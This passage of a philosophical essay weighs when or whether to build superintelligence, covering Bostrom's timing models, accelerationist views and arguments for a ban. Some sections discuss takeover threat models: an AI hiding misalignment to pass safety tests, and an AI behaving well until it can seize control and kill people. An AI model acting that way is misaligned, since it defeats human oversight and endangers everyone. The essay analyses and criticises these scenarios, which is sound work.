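Better medicine would also reduce the harm from delaying superintelligence. If people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of us would still be alive at the end. He notes that specialized AI might bring this about, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is an important gap, because people should find out whether a safer way to extend their lives might work as well before they accept the risk of superintelligence.

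### Reaching the capability fast and then pausing

The models discussed so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom's later models divide the time before launch into two stages. In the first, nobody can yet build the system, and safety researchers work with weaker ones. In the second, the system exists, but its developers hold it back from full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second stage, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it in their work. He expects it to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

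In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause once the capability exists is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. If people can also shorten the five-year wait, the best plan for the two lower risks is to get the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would then launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would.

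The length of these pauses depends largely on his assumptions about how quickly the risk falls. He supposes that, once the system exists, the risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, then at 25% a year for one more year, and slowly after that. Many of the best pauses in his tables last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years, the points at which the risk starts to fall more slowly. If researchers needed five years with a working system to understand it, the best pause could be much longer.

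Bostrom's strategy also needs someone to pause at the right moment. Competition already pushes companies to reach the capability fast, but a pause is much harder to arrange. A company can pause alone only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom says the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. People may therefore get the speed without the extra safety that was supposed to justify it.

Safety tests let people use the results to decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model of testing, nobody knows the true risk at first, and a system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. People launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years,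 and the risk rises slightly. Testing always helps in the model, but only because dangerous systems tend to fail. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. Passing a test would then be weak evidence that such a system was safe.

### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date varies from person to person. In the worked example, a person with ten years left to live should want to launch at once, even if the risk were nearly 50%, while a person with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost four years. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

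Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off. Bostrom concludes that on this view the best date for superintelligence would be earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor usually gain from speed. He rejects the idea that people who have lived 70 years have already had a full life and would gain little from more years. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age because it often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value their time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

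The argument about the poor is weaker than the one about the old because it depends on poor people receiving the new treatments and sharing in the new wealth. If access were slow or unequal, they would bear the full risk of extinction for a much smaller benefit. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but leaves this possibility out of his analysis.

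### How much risk is wealth worth?

Many arguments for fast AI progress appeal to prosperity more than to longer lives. *The AI Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2024), examines how much existential risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

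Jones's 2023 working paper begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the growth no longer makes up for the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption ($250,000 compared with $40,000).

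If γ is 1, that ratio rises so slowly that people should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the AI brought a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should never turn it on, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the sharp change in results between them is more informative than either result alone.

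His second model treats the danger as a single gamble. It gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for various benefits:

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one because, as Jones puts it, a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units". In his model, the death rate is 1% a year and people discount the future by another 1%, so each later year counts about 2% less than the one before. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing everything exactly cancels that gain, which accounts for most of the figures in the last column for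 γ of 2 or 3.

Jones's results support Bostrom's emphasis on lifespan, but they count against accepting a large risk for prosperity alone. Economists mostly use values of γ above 1, and at those values even enormous wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent for someone who already lives comfortably. Poor people could reasonably accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

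When this model gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls toward zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more is at stake. But it can exceed 90% if AI halves the death rate. One reason is that Jones counts future people and holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives also make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

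Jones mentions two reasons for more caution. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. It also leaves out the option of waiting while the risk falls. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, includes that option and, after a 2025 correction to its code, shows that a pause is sometimes best.

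### Future people and present preferences

Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations. In much of his earlier work, Bostrom argued that their interests are a powerful reason to prevent extinction. Häggström calls the passage that restricts the new paper to people alive today a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless advice readers will take from the paper. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that includes future generations.

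Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a discussion there of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on a slim chance of immortality. The launch-or-never model does have this implication. Suppose a medieval king had a potion with a 4% chance of giving all living people 1,400 more years and a 96% chance of killing them. If they otherwise had 40 years left, the potion would raise their life expectancy, so the model would favor using it, even though no one alive today would have been born if it had failed.

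Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, so it is worth knowing what it implies. He added that most political decisions rest on an even narrower view, since voters care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but it greatly limits what the results can justify. Someone who gives future people even moderate weight can't simply adopt Bostrom's dates, and, as the worked example showed, a delay of several years may be only slightly worse for people alive today.

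People alive today also care about more than how long and how well they live. Häggström thinks that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would not answer 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, noted that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He also pointed out that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's preferences, even though a real patient decides whether to have the operation.

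Bostrom answered that concern for children favors waiting, but concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two may roughly balance. He thinks AI could help people understand the world, which most already find largely mysterious. As for the patient, he said calculating the tradeoffs can inform a decision without settling who should make it. Häggström would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

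The answer about children and parents applies only to relatives who are already alive. Extinction would also defeat the hopes of a woman who wants grandchildren, and she is an existing person whose interests should count even on a person-affecting view. It is less clear how many people care strongly about humanity's survival. One participant in the discussion cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

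Another participant objected that death is not the worst possible outcome. AI might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, and technology that could extend life could also prolong suffering. Bostrom's models don't include such outcomes. Including them would lower the acceptable risk, and could lower it further the longer people would live.

### The dispute over the 97%

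Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that would die. One reader used this to argue that if a 97% risk that everyone dies is worth taking, then so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Life expectancy is the same in both cases. Most people would find the plan monstrous, but for anyone who cares at all about the future it is better than the gamble, since some people would survive to rebuild.

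Bostrom replied that the 97% figure was meant to show only when launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models consider more factors. He also suggested that running a lottery and killing the losers may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The lottery would also produce extreme inequality between winners and losers, which some people consider bad in itself.

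The first reply is right, so it would be a mistake to cite 97% as the level of risk that Bostrom thinks humanity should accept. The later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the best date for launching comes when the risk is 20%, the equivalent plan would kill a fifth of humanity so that the rest could live much longer. The distinction between killing people and allowing progress may help defend a government that decides not to intervene, but it does much less to defend the company that launches the system, because if the launch fails, the company has killed people who never agreed to the gamble.

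### Why Bostrom recommends no policy

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His models assume that someone can choose the launch date. Nobody has that much control, and he describes many ways in which an attempted pause could backfire. For those who want a practical summary, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Kulveit expects people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration despite these qualifications. The surgery comparison makes this easy, since it is memorable and appears in the paper without the restriction to people alive today. But someone who uses Bostrom's models to defend fast progress also has to accept the pause before deployment, which can last for years when the risk is higher.

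## The case for letting AI replace humanity

In Bostrom's models, everyone's death means losing everything at stake. Some people accept fast AI progress because they don't share that assumption. They expect AI to replace humanity, and they either welcome this or think nobody can prevent it. Few defend the idea openly, but it has spread. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona reports that tech billionaires and far-right thinkers have taken up Land, a philosopher whose vision of AI once looked like fringe raving.

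### What extinction would destroy

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres sorted views about human extinction by what they find bad in it. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. On equivalence views, nothing else about it could be bad, so it would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity died out peacefully. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what would have come afterwards, such as future generations, art and unfinished science. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people would be better, because of how much people suffer or harm other species. Most pro-extinctionists still oppose killing. David Benatar, for example, thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, but accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

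Most people who welcome replacement by AI reason like further-loss theorists rather than pro-extinctionists. They care about the long future of intelligence and think that machines can supply it. Some definitions even let them say that humanity could survive if an AI killed every member of our species. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as human any descendants with at least our moral status, including non-biological ones.

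### A process nobody steers

The English philosopher Nick Land wrote in 1994 that nothing human would make it out of the near future. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he uses the idea of feedback to explain why. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct any drift from a set temperature. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Land thinks that commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop, in which sales pay for machines and better machines produce more to sell. In his view, the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." As it speeds up, people have less time to make decisions, so public debate about AI begins too late.

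According to Palladium, Land thinks capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, in the sense that markets, corporate planning and engineering process information in the service of growth. For now they run on human brains, but Land expects computers to let capitalism do without us. On this view, people first built up resources to achieve other goals, but building them up has since become an end in itself.

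Land is right that competition can push companies to hand over decisions to machines even if they would all prefer to leave those decisions to people. But positive feedback doesn't make a process ungovernable. Epidemics and bank runs also feed on themselves, and people have stopped both. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study of Land's concept of capital, finds contradictions in the idea that capital could break away from human subjects. An obvious difficulty is that money and property exist only because people recognize them. If machines no longer needed that recognition, they would rule by force, and Land would need a separate argument that they could do so.

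Unconditional accelerationists, whose movement grew out of Land's work, try to prove that steering is impossible. Edmund Berger makes the case in Synthetic Zero's *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis* (2017), using Ross Ashby's work on homeostats, devices that keep changing their settings until they all reach a stable state together. Four connected homeostats with 25 states each have 25⁴, or about 390,000, possible combinations and could settle in a couple of seconds. A hundred have 25¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁰, and finding a stable combination would take far longer than the age of the universe. Berger concludes that no plan, even a decentralized one, can stabilize a complex society for long unless it suppresses most of what people do.

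The calculation assumes that every part affects every other part and that the parts reach stability by chance. Large organizations avoid the problem by dividing into units that make most of their own decisions. People also do not have to control a whole society to limit one activity within it. For example, a government can enforce a speed limit without planning where anyone drives.

Members of the movement reject the criticism, often made, that they advise people to "do nothing". Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* quotes the writer Vincent Garton, who answers the question of what is to be done with "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go." In his view, people may pursue whatever they think good, but nobody needs to direct the whole. *U/Acc Primer* compares asking for an accelerationist program of action to asking for one based on the theory of gravity, though it concedes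 that capitalism is not as fixed as gravity.

That concession undermines the conclusion. The argument needs no premise about whether extinction would be bad, because it rests on the claim that collective effort can't change the outcome. If effort can change the outcome even a little, people have to ask how bad extinction would be, and "let go" no longer follows. A commenter on Berger's essay, drawing on the philosopher Ray Brassier's criticism of Land, also worries that if most people stop trying to steer, some small group will probably do it without their knowledge.

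### From what wins to what is good

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more cheerful movement that began online in 2022. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos, is one of its founders. His company Extropic designs AI hardware and raised $14.1 million, according to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base e/acc on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They cite the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings. They infer that futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder) are exponentially more likely. Living things are good at this, intelligent ones are better, and a market economy is better still. They want to follow this "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilizations, and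 they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Even as physics, this argument doesn't support hurrying. The laws of thermodynamics determine which changes can happen without outside help, but very little about how fast they happen. Gasoline and air have a strong thermodynamic tendency to burn, yet a full tank can sit in a garage for months without igniting. Entropy is also a poor measure of progress, since burning a library produces more of it than keeping the library open.

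The ethical step is worse, because the fact that a process tends to win doesn't show that it ought to. A reader of the notes imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Nobody would accept this, even if the doctor were right about the nitrogen cycle. A contributor to the online discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that supporters answer this objection by saying that it is pointless to fight the universe. They are then predicting what will happen instead of defending the claim that it is good.

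Jezos and bayeslord also cite Fisher's theorem, which says that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They take this as a reason to let many companies experiment and to regulate them lightly. This approach is sensible for most products, but like learning from mistakes, it works only if some people survive the failures.

In the discussion of *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a defender of the movement calls it a smear to say that Jezos would accept a murderous AI. According to this defender, Jezos thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value. This is a much better position, but it makes the physics irrelevant to the moral question, which now depends on whether AI would be conscious. Jezos and bayeslord answer that "zombie" minds, which are intelligent but experience nothing, would lose out to conscious ones. They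 give little reason to believe this. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think the programs experience anything.

Land has his own argument for valuing intelligence above everything else. In his essay "Will-to-Think", he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, since we trust nothing more than intelligence to tell us what is right. However, Gandhi could instead look for a safer pill, or first work out which changes to his values would be improvements. The example also leaves out what makes replacement frightening, which is that the people replaced would die rather than become wiser. Gandhi survives the pill and gets to hold the new values.

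### Succession as something to be proud of

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) described AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, one to embrace with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he argued that no government or shared point of view directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now, and he thinks we can choose to see them as our offspring.

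Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* also reports Sutton's moral argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He is right to worry if such systems can suffer or have aims that matter to them. But this concerns how to treat them once they exist, and it may be a reason not to create them yet. If a company's only options are to enslave these systems or surrender to them, it should wait until it has found another.

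Sutton prefers decentralized cooperation to central control based on fear. People with different goals do cooperate, partly because they are useful to one another and none of them is strong enough to ignore the rest. But Sutton also predicts that power will pass to AI, which would remove much of what makes this cooperation work.

The comparison with children only partly supports Sutton's argument. Parents can be proud of children who surpass them, but that depends on how the children turn out, and few would be proud of a child who murdered the family. His argument therefore needs the handover to be peaceful, and it needs AI to carry on what was valuable about us, a premise that further-loss theorists might accept. Neither condition is a reason to hurry. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades and calls the outcome an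 "unalloyed good". If it is as good as he thinks, a slower and better-prepared handover would lose little of it.

### How AI differs from an asteroid

Other defenders of fast AI agree that replacement would be a disaster for everyone alive, but deny that it would be as bad as an asteroid strike that wiped out complex life. Bostrom argued in 2003 that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because a future in space could hold more than 10²³ lives. The asteroid might permanently close off that future. An AI that killed us would still exist and could build a civilization and settle the galaxy itself.

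If that is right, the harm to weigh is the death of about eight billion people, and faster medical progress could also prevent deaths. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. If AI could prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would be justified only if it lowered the risk by about 0.8 points or more. Delaying one year to lower the risk by ten points would clearly be justified, but delaying ten years to lower it by one point would not.

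The difference between AI and an asteroid is real, and it means that Bostrom's old argument can't simply carry over. But the reply works only if the AI's future would be about as good as ours. Let v be the value of that future as a fraction of the value of a human one. The loss from replacement, measured in human lives, is then

loss = 10²³ × (1 − v)

If v is 0.99, the loss is still 10²¹ lives, more than a hundred billion times the number of people now alive. If the successors experience nothing, v may be zero, and Bostrom's argument applies in full. Defenders answer, plausibly, that minds don't have to be biological to be conscious. But a system can be intelligent without being conscious, and a conscious one might be miserable or care only about something trivial.

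If we knew nothing about the successors, it would be fair to assume that v could just as easily be greater than 1. But in this scenario they have killed eight billion people to get what they wanted, which is some evidence that they don't place much value on the lives of others, and perhaps not on one another's.

Defenders also argue that a delay would have no predictable effect over billions of years unless it permanently changed which kind of AI took over. This argument is harder for supporters of delay to answer. Their best reply is that a superintelligence would protect its goals from change, so a few years spent getting those goals right could matter for as long as the AI survived.

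### The people who would be killed

Even if the successors would be conscious, happy and better than us in every way, killing people to make room for them would wrong the people killed. A landlord who poisons his tenants can't excuse himself by pointing out that the new tenants are happier. This objection doesn't depend on a theory about the value of future generations, so equivalence theorists, who see no loss in an empty world, can oppose a violent AI takeover as strongly as anyone.

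This objection doesn't apply to every kind of replacement. If people gradually chose to have fewer children, or to merge with machines, over several centuries, that wouldn't necessarily wrong anyone. A further-loss theorist might even welcome the change if the successors were good enough. But a company racing to build a system it can't control doesn't give people that choice.

### Serving a process that needs no help

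In a Palladium essay, Wolf Tivy accepts much of Land's diagnosis but rejects the idea that people should therefore help machines replace humanity. If machines will replace us whatever we do, Tivy suggests, then perhaps it isn't our problem, and we may as well get on with living well. Inevitability gives no one a reason to help. A person who gives up having a family to hasten the inevitable has sacrificed it for nothing. If the process does need such people, they can refuse to help, so it isn't inevitable.

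Tivy also uses Land's Darwinism to argue against his admirers. In nature and in markets, the agents that prosper mostly look after their own interests. Someone who devotes everything to the growth of intelligence in general is likely to lose out to rivals who don't.

This reply doesn't work against someone who has separate grounds for thinking that replacement would be good. Even if replacement is certain, its date may not be, so an admirer of Sutton could reasonably want it sooner. But then the argument depends on the successors being good, and calling them inevitable adds nothing to it. Tivy's advice not to worry about humanity's long-term destiny has a similar weakness. It makes sense if nobody can affect whether AI replaces us, but people have good reason to worry if they can influence that or what the successors are like.

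## The case for resisting

Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought that people could still decide whether machines would replace them but would soon lose the chance. Although he insisted that he was no enemy of technology, his Wired essay *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000) asked scientists to give up some kinds of research altogether.

### Joy and the relinquishment debate

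Joy feared three fields: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. The products of all three might be able to copy themselves, as an engineered germ can, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Work in these fields also takes far fewer resources than building older weapons did. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would soon let a small group do enormous damage.

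Joy considered whether people could defend themselves against dangerous technologies. Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself, much as a person's immune system can attack their body. He concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

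Joy cited as a precedent the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons took great effort to create, but once they existed, terrorists or hostile states could easily copy them, so the United States was safer without them. International bans on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but secretly kept a huge program. He admitted that inspections would be harder for technologies that companies want to sell.

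The philosopher Max More replied to Joy in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that relinquishment can't work because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such medical and military value. If only some did, responsible people would disarm and leave the most dangerous tools to everyone else. He also called relinquishment unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which belief in God looks like the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. More thought Joy had likewise assumed that caution required little sacrifice, when billions of people were suffering from illnesses that the new technologies might cure.

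More went further and said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved our odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge above mere survival. That is a reasonable way to run one's own life, but an odd reason to risk extinction, which would also end the search for knowledge unless machines carried it on.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, gave a more useful reply. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he agreed that the dangers were real and that a responsible answer included giving some things up. He objected to giving up whole fields because that would push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would pursue it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, while other work on nanotechnology continued.

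Most people who now want to stop superintelligence are closer to Kurzweil's method than to Joy's. They would leave alone software that reads medical scans, and often today's chatbots too. Frontier AI also needs enormous data centers, so it is much harder to pursue in secret than the research Joy had in mind. But it is hard to draw a fine-grained line through a general technology. Improvements that bring a system closer to superintelligence may also make it better at medicine, so even a narrow ban could sacrifice some of the benefits that More cared about.

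Another critic, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, wrote in MIT Technology Review that we can't tell whether cars have been good for society even with hindsight, so we can hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo. This resembles Cowen's agnosticism and has the same weakness. Joy needed to know only whether a technology might kill everyone, not whether it would be good on balance, and people in 1900 could have answered the first question about cars.

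### When the worse forecast should prevail

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Suppose some researchers expect AI to cure most diseases, others expect it to kill everyone, and nobody can show who is right. Under Jonas's rule, governments should act on the second forecast.

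He had two main reasons. Modern technology changes the world faster than anyone can predict, and its effects build on one another, so people may be unable to undo an early mistake. He also thought that although people may risk their own fortunes, and almost every decision puts somebody else at some risk, nobody may stake everything that other people have. The rule therefore applies even when disaster is not the more likely outcome.

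As one exception, Jonas allowed a leader to risk everything to prevent an extreme evil, though never to gain a great good, because people can live without the greatest good. Bostrom's surgery analogy seems to appeal to this exception, since it presents superintelligence as an escape from certain death. Jonas would probably have rejected that appeal, because in a late essay he called mortality a blessing as well as a burden, since it makes room for new people who see the world afresh. Someone whose child is dying may find this hard to accept, but the human species has always survived the deaths of its members.

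The standard objection is that a rule like this forbids everything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised it against strong forms of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Suppose banning advanced AI would leave us unable to stop an engineered plague that kills everyone. Then the ban also risks extinction, so a rule against risking extinction forbids both banning advanced AI and building it.

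One way to rescue the rule is to restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), using conditions he took from John Rawls. He would have people choose the option with the least bad worst case only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities
- they care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept

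He also counts only realistic scenarios, so a critic can't defeat the rule by inventing a far-fetched plague.

With AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy, comfortable 25-year-old may care little about having more than an ordinary long life, but a patient with six months to live cares a great deal about living longer. Gardiner's version therefore works well against people who would gamble humanity for more wealth, but less well against those who would do so to save their own lives. Resisters can add that governments could end a pause if the danger from plagues grew, while nobody could undo extinction. That is a real advantage of pausing, although deaths during the pause would also be irreversible.

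### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, it will kill everyone on Earth. They don't think this case is very uncertain, so they don't need a rule for uncertain cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers make AI. An AI system is a vast collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the system performs well. Nobody writes its goals into it, and nobody can find them by inspecting the numbers. Training rewards good behavior, but many different goals could produce the same behavior during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, which favored ancestors who passed on their genes, yet resulted in people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence's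 preferences to be just as loosely related to what its makers wanted.

They then argue that hardly any of these strange preferences would be best satisfied by a world full of living, free people. The system would have reason to act against us even if it didn't hate us, because we would be using energy and materials that it could put to other purposes, and we might build a rival to it. It would also win any conflict, by means we probably couldn't foresee.

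Engineers usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with an AI strong enough to take over. Researchers can practice on weaker systems, but their methods must then work the first time on the stronger one, which will differ in ways they may not have noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can go out and repair.

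Each step is plausible, but near-certainty about the conclusion requires very high confidence in each step. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways people could survive. Two of them, a scientific barrier and a ban, would prevent the system from being built, so they don't apply to a claim about what happens "if anyone builds it". The other two are that the system's goals might leave people unharmed, or that people might detect and disable a dangerous system. To be 95% sure of disaster, someone would have to be about 97.5% sure that each of these fails, since 0.975 × 0.975 ≈ 0.95.

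The comparison with evolution doesn't justify that much confidence. It shows that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss by enough to kill everyone. Developers can also do things that evolution couldn't, such as examining a system's internal workings, testing it in situations designed to expose bad goals and retraining it. And if AI improves in small steps, the last system too weak to take over might be a good guide to the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever system with bad goals will behave well until it no longer has to. That possibility is serious enough to make the risk high, but it doesn't make disaster almost certain.

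Yudkowsky and Soares base their proposed ban on the idea that a single builder anywhere could kill everyone. Governments would agree by treaty to place all large collections of advanced AI chips under international monitoring. Their book suggests that the limit for unmonitored chips might have to be as low as eight of the best ones from 2024. The ban would also cover research into more efficient AI methods, because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If a country built a forbidden data center and ignored every warning, other countries would have to be ready to destroy the data center, even if that country had nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to do this openly and under law, and they oppose violence by individuals.

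Feasibility aside, whether such a ban is justified depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. If that is almost certain, it makes sense to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could still support the treaty and the monitoring, but would need a much stronger argument for the airstrikes.

### Why a small risk can be enough

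A person can oppose rapid AI progress without thinking that disaster is likely. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their two closest relatives. The bridge ahead has started to rise for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, even though the jump would probably succeed.

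Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. OpenAI released it and no catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that the decision was wise, since the driver's jump would also end safely 99 times out of 100. Häggström thinks Altman should show more restraint than the driver for three reasons. The stakes are far larger with AI, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

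The larger stakes don't all favor restraint, because the possible benefits are larger too. If people have 40 years left on average, a 1% risk of death shortens each person's life expectancy by almost five months. Nobody would accept that loss to save five minutes. A slightly better chatbot is very unlikely to be worth five months of life to the average person either, but a cure for aging would be worth far more. So the taxi comparison fits a company that takes such a risk to release its next product, but not Bostrom's argument about superintelligence and longer lives.

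The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, because he thought the hope that AI might save us from other threats was worth that much risk. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but he says his own is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

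Aaronson's 2% tolerance is stricter than it sounds. It is far below Bostrom's thresholds. It is also below the median AI researcher's 2023 estimate of the risk, which was 5%, and the 10% to 25% that Amodei gave the same year, according to Häggström. Someone with Aaronson's tolerance who believes either estimate should want AI development to stop until the risk is lower.

The limit also has to cover AI development as a whole. Suppose instead that each company applies it separately to each new model. If every release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance that n releases kill everyone is

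risk = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

After 35 releases, this comes to about 51%. To keep the total at 2%, the risk of each release would have to be below 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. Häggström notes, without the formula, that extinction becomes more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. With several companies each releasing several models a year, that could take only a few years.

The releases may not be independent. If the danger comes from a single flaw that all the models share, 35 releases together might be hardly riskier than one, because the flaw is either fatal or it isn't. But later models are more capable, so the risk of each release could rise. In either case, a company can't decide whether its own release is acceptable without considering how much risk everyone else has already taken.

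Häggström argues that developers should have to show that a system's risk is small before they release it. He doubts that current safety tests can do this, because no finite set of tests can cover everything a model will meet once millions of people use it. The testers also have to use the model themselves, so if it were dangerously good at manipulating people, they would be its first targets.

The case for resisting doesn't depend on future generations. Häggström has some sympathy for arguments that count them, but considers them an impractical detour when the people at risk include his readers and their families. He is also wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously without treating it as decisive, but he doesn't need such calculations when the risk is several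 percent.

### Who agreed to the risk?

The taxi driver's question to his passengers raises a separate objection about consent, which would matter even if the gamble were a good one. Altman has sought consent from few if any of the eight billion people whose lives his company may be risking. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent before a dangerous operation, and one could argue that AI companies should meet the same standard.

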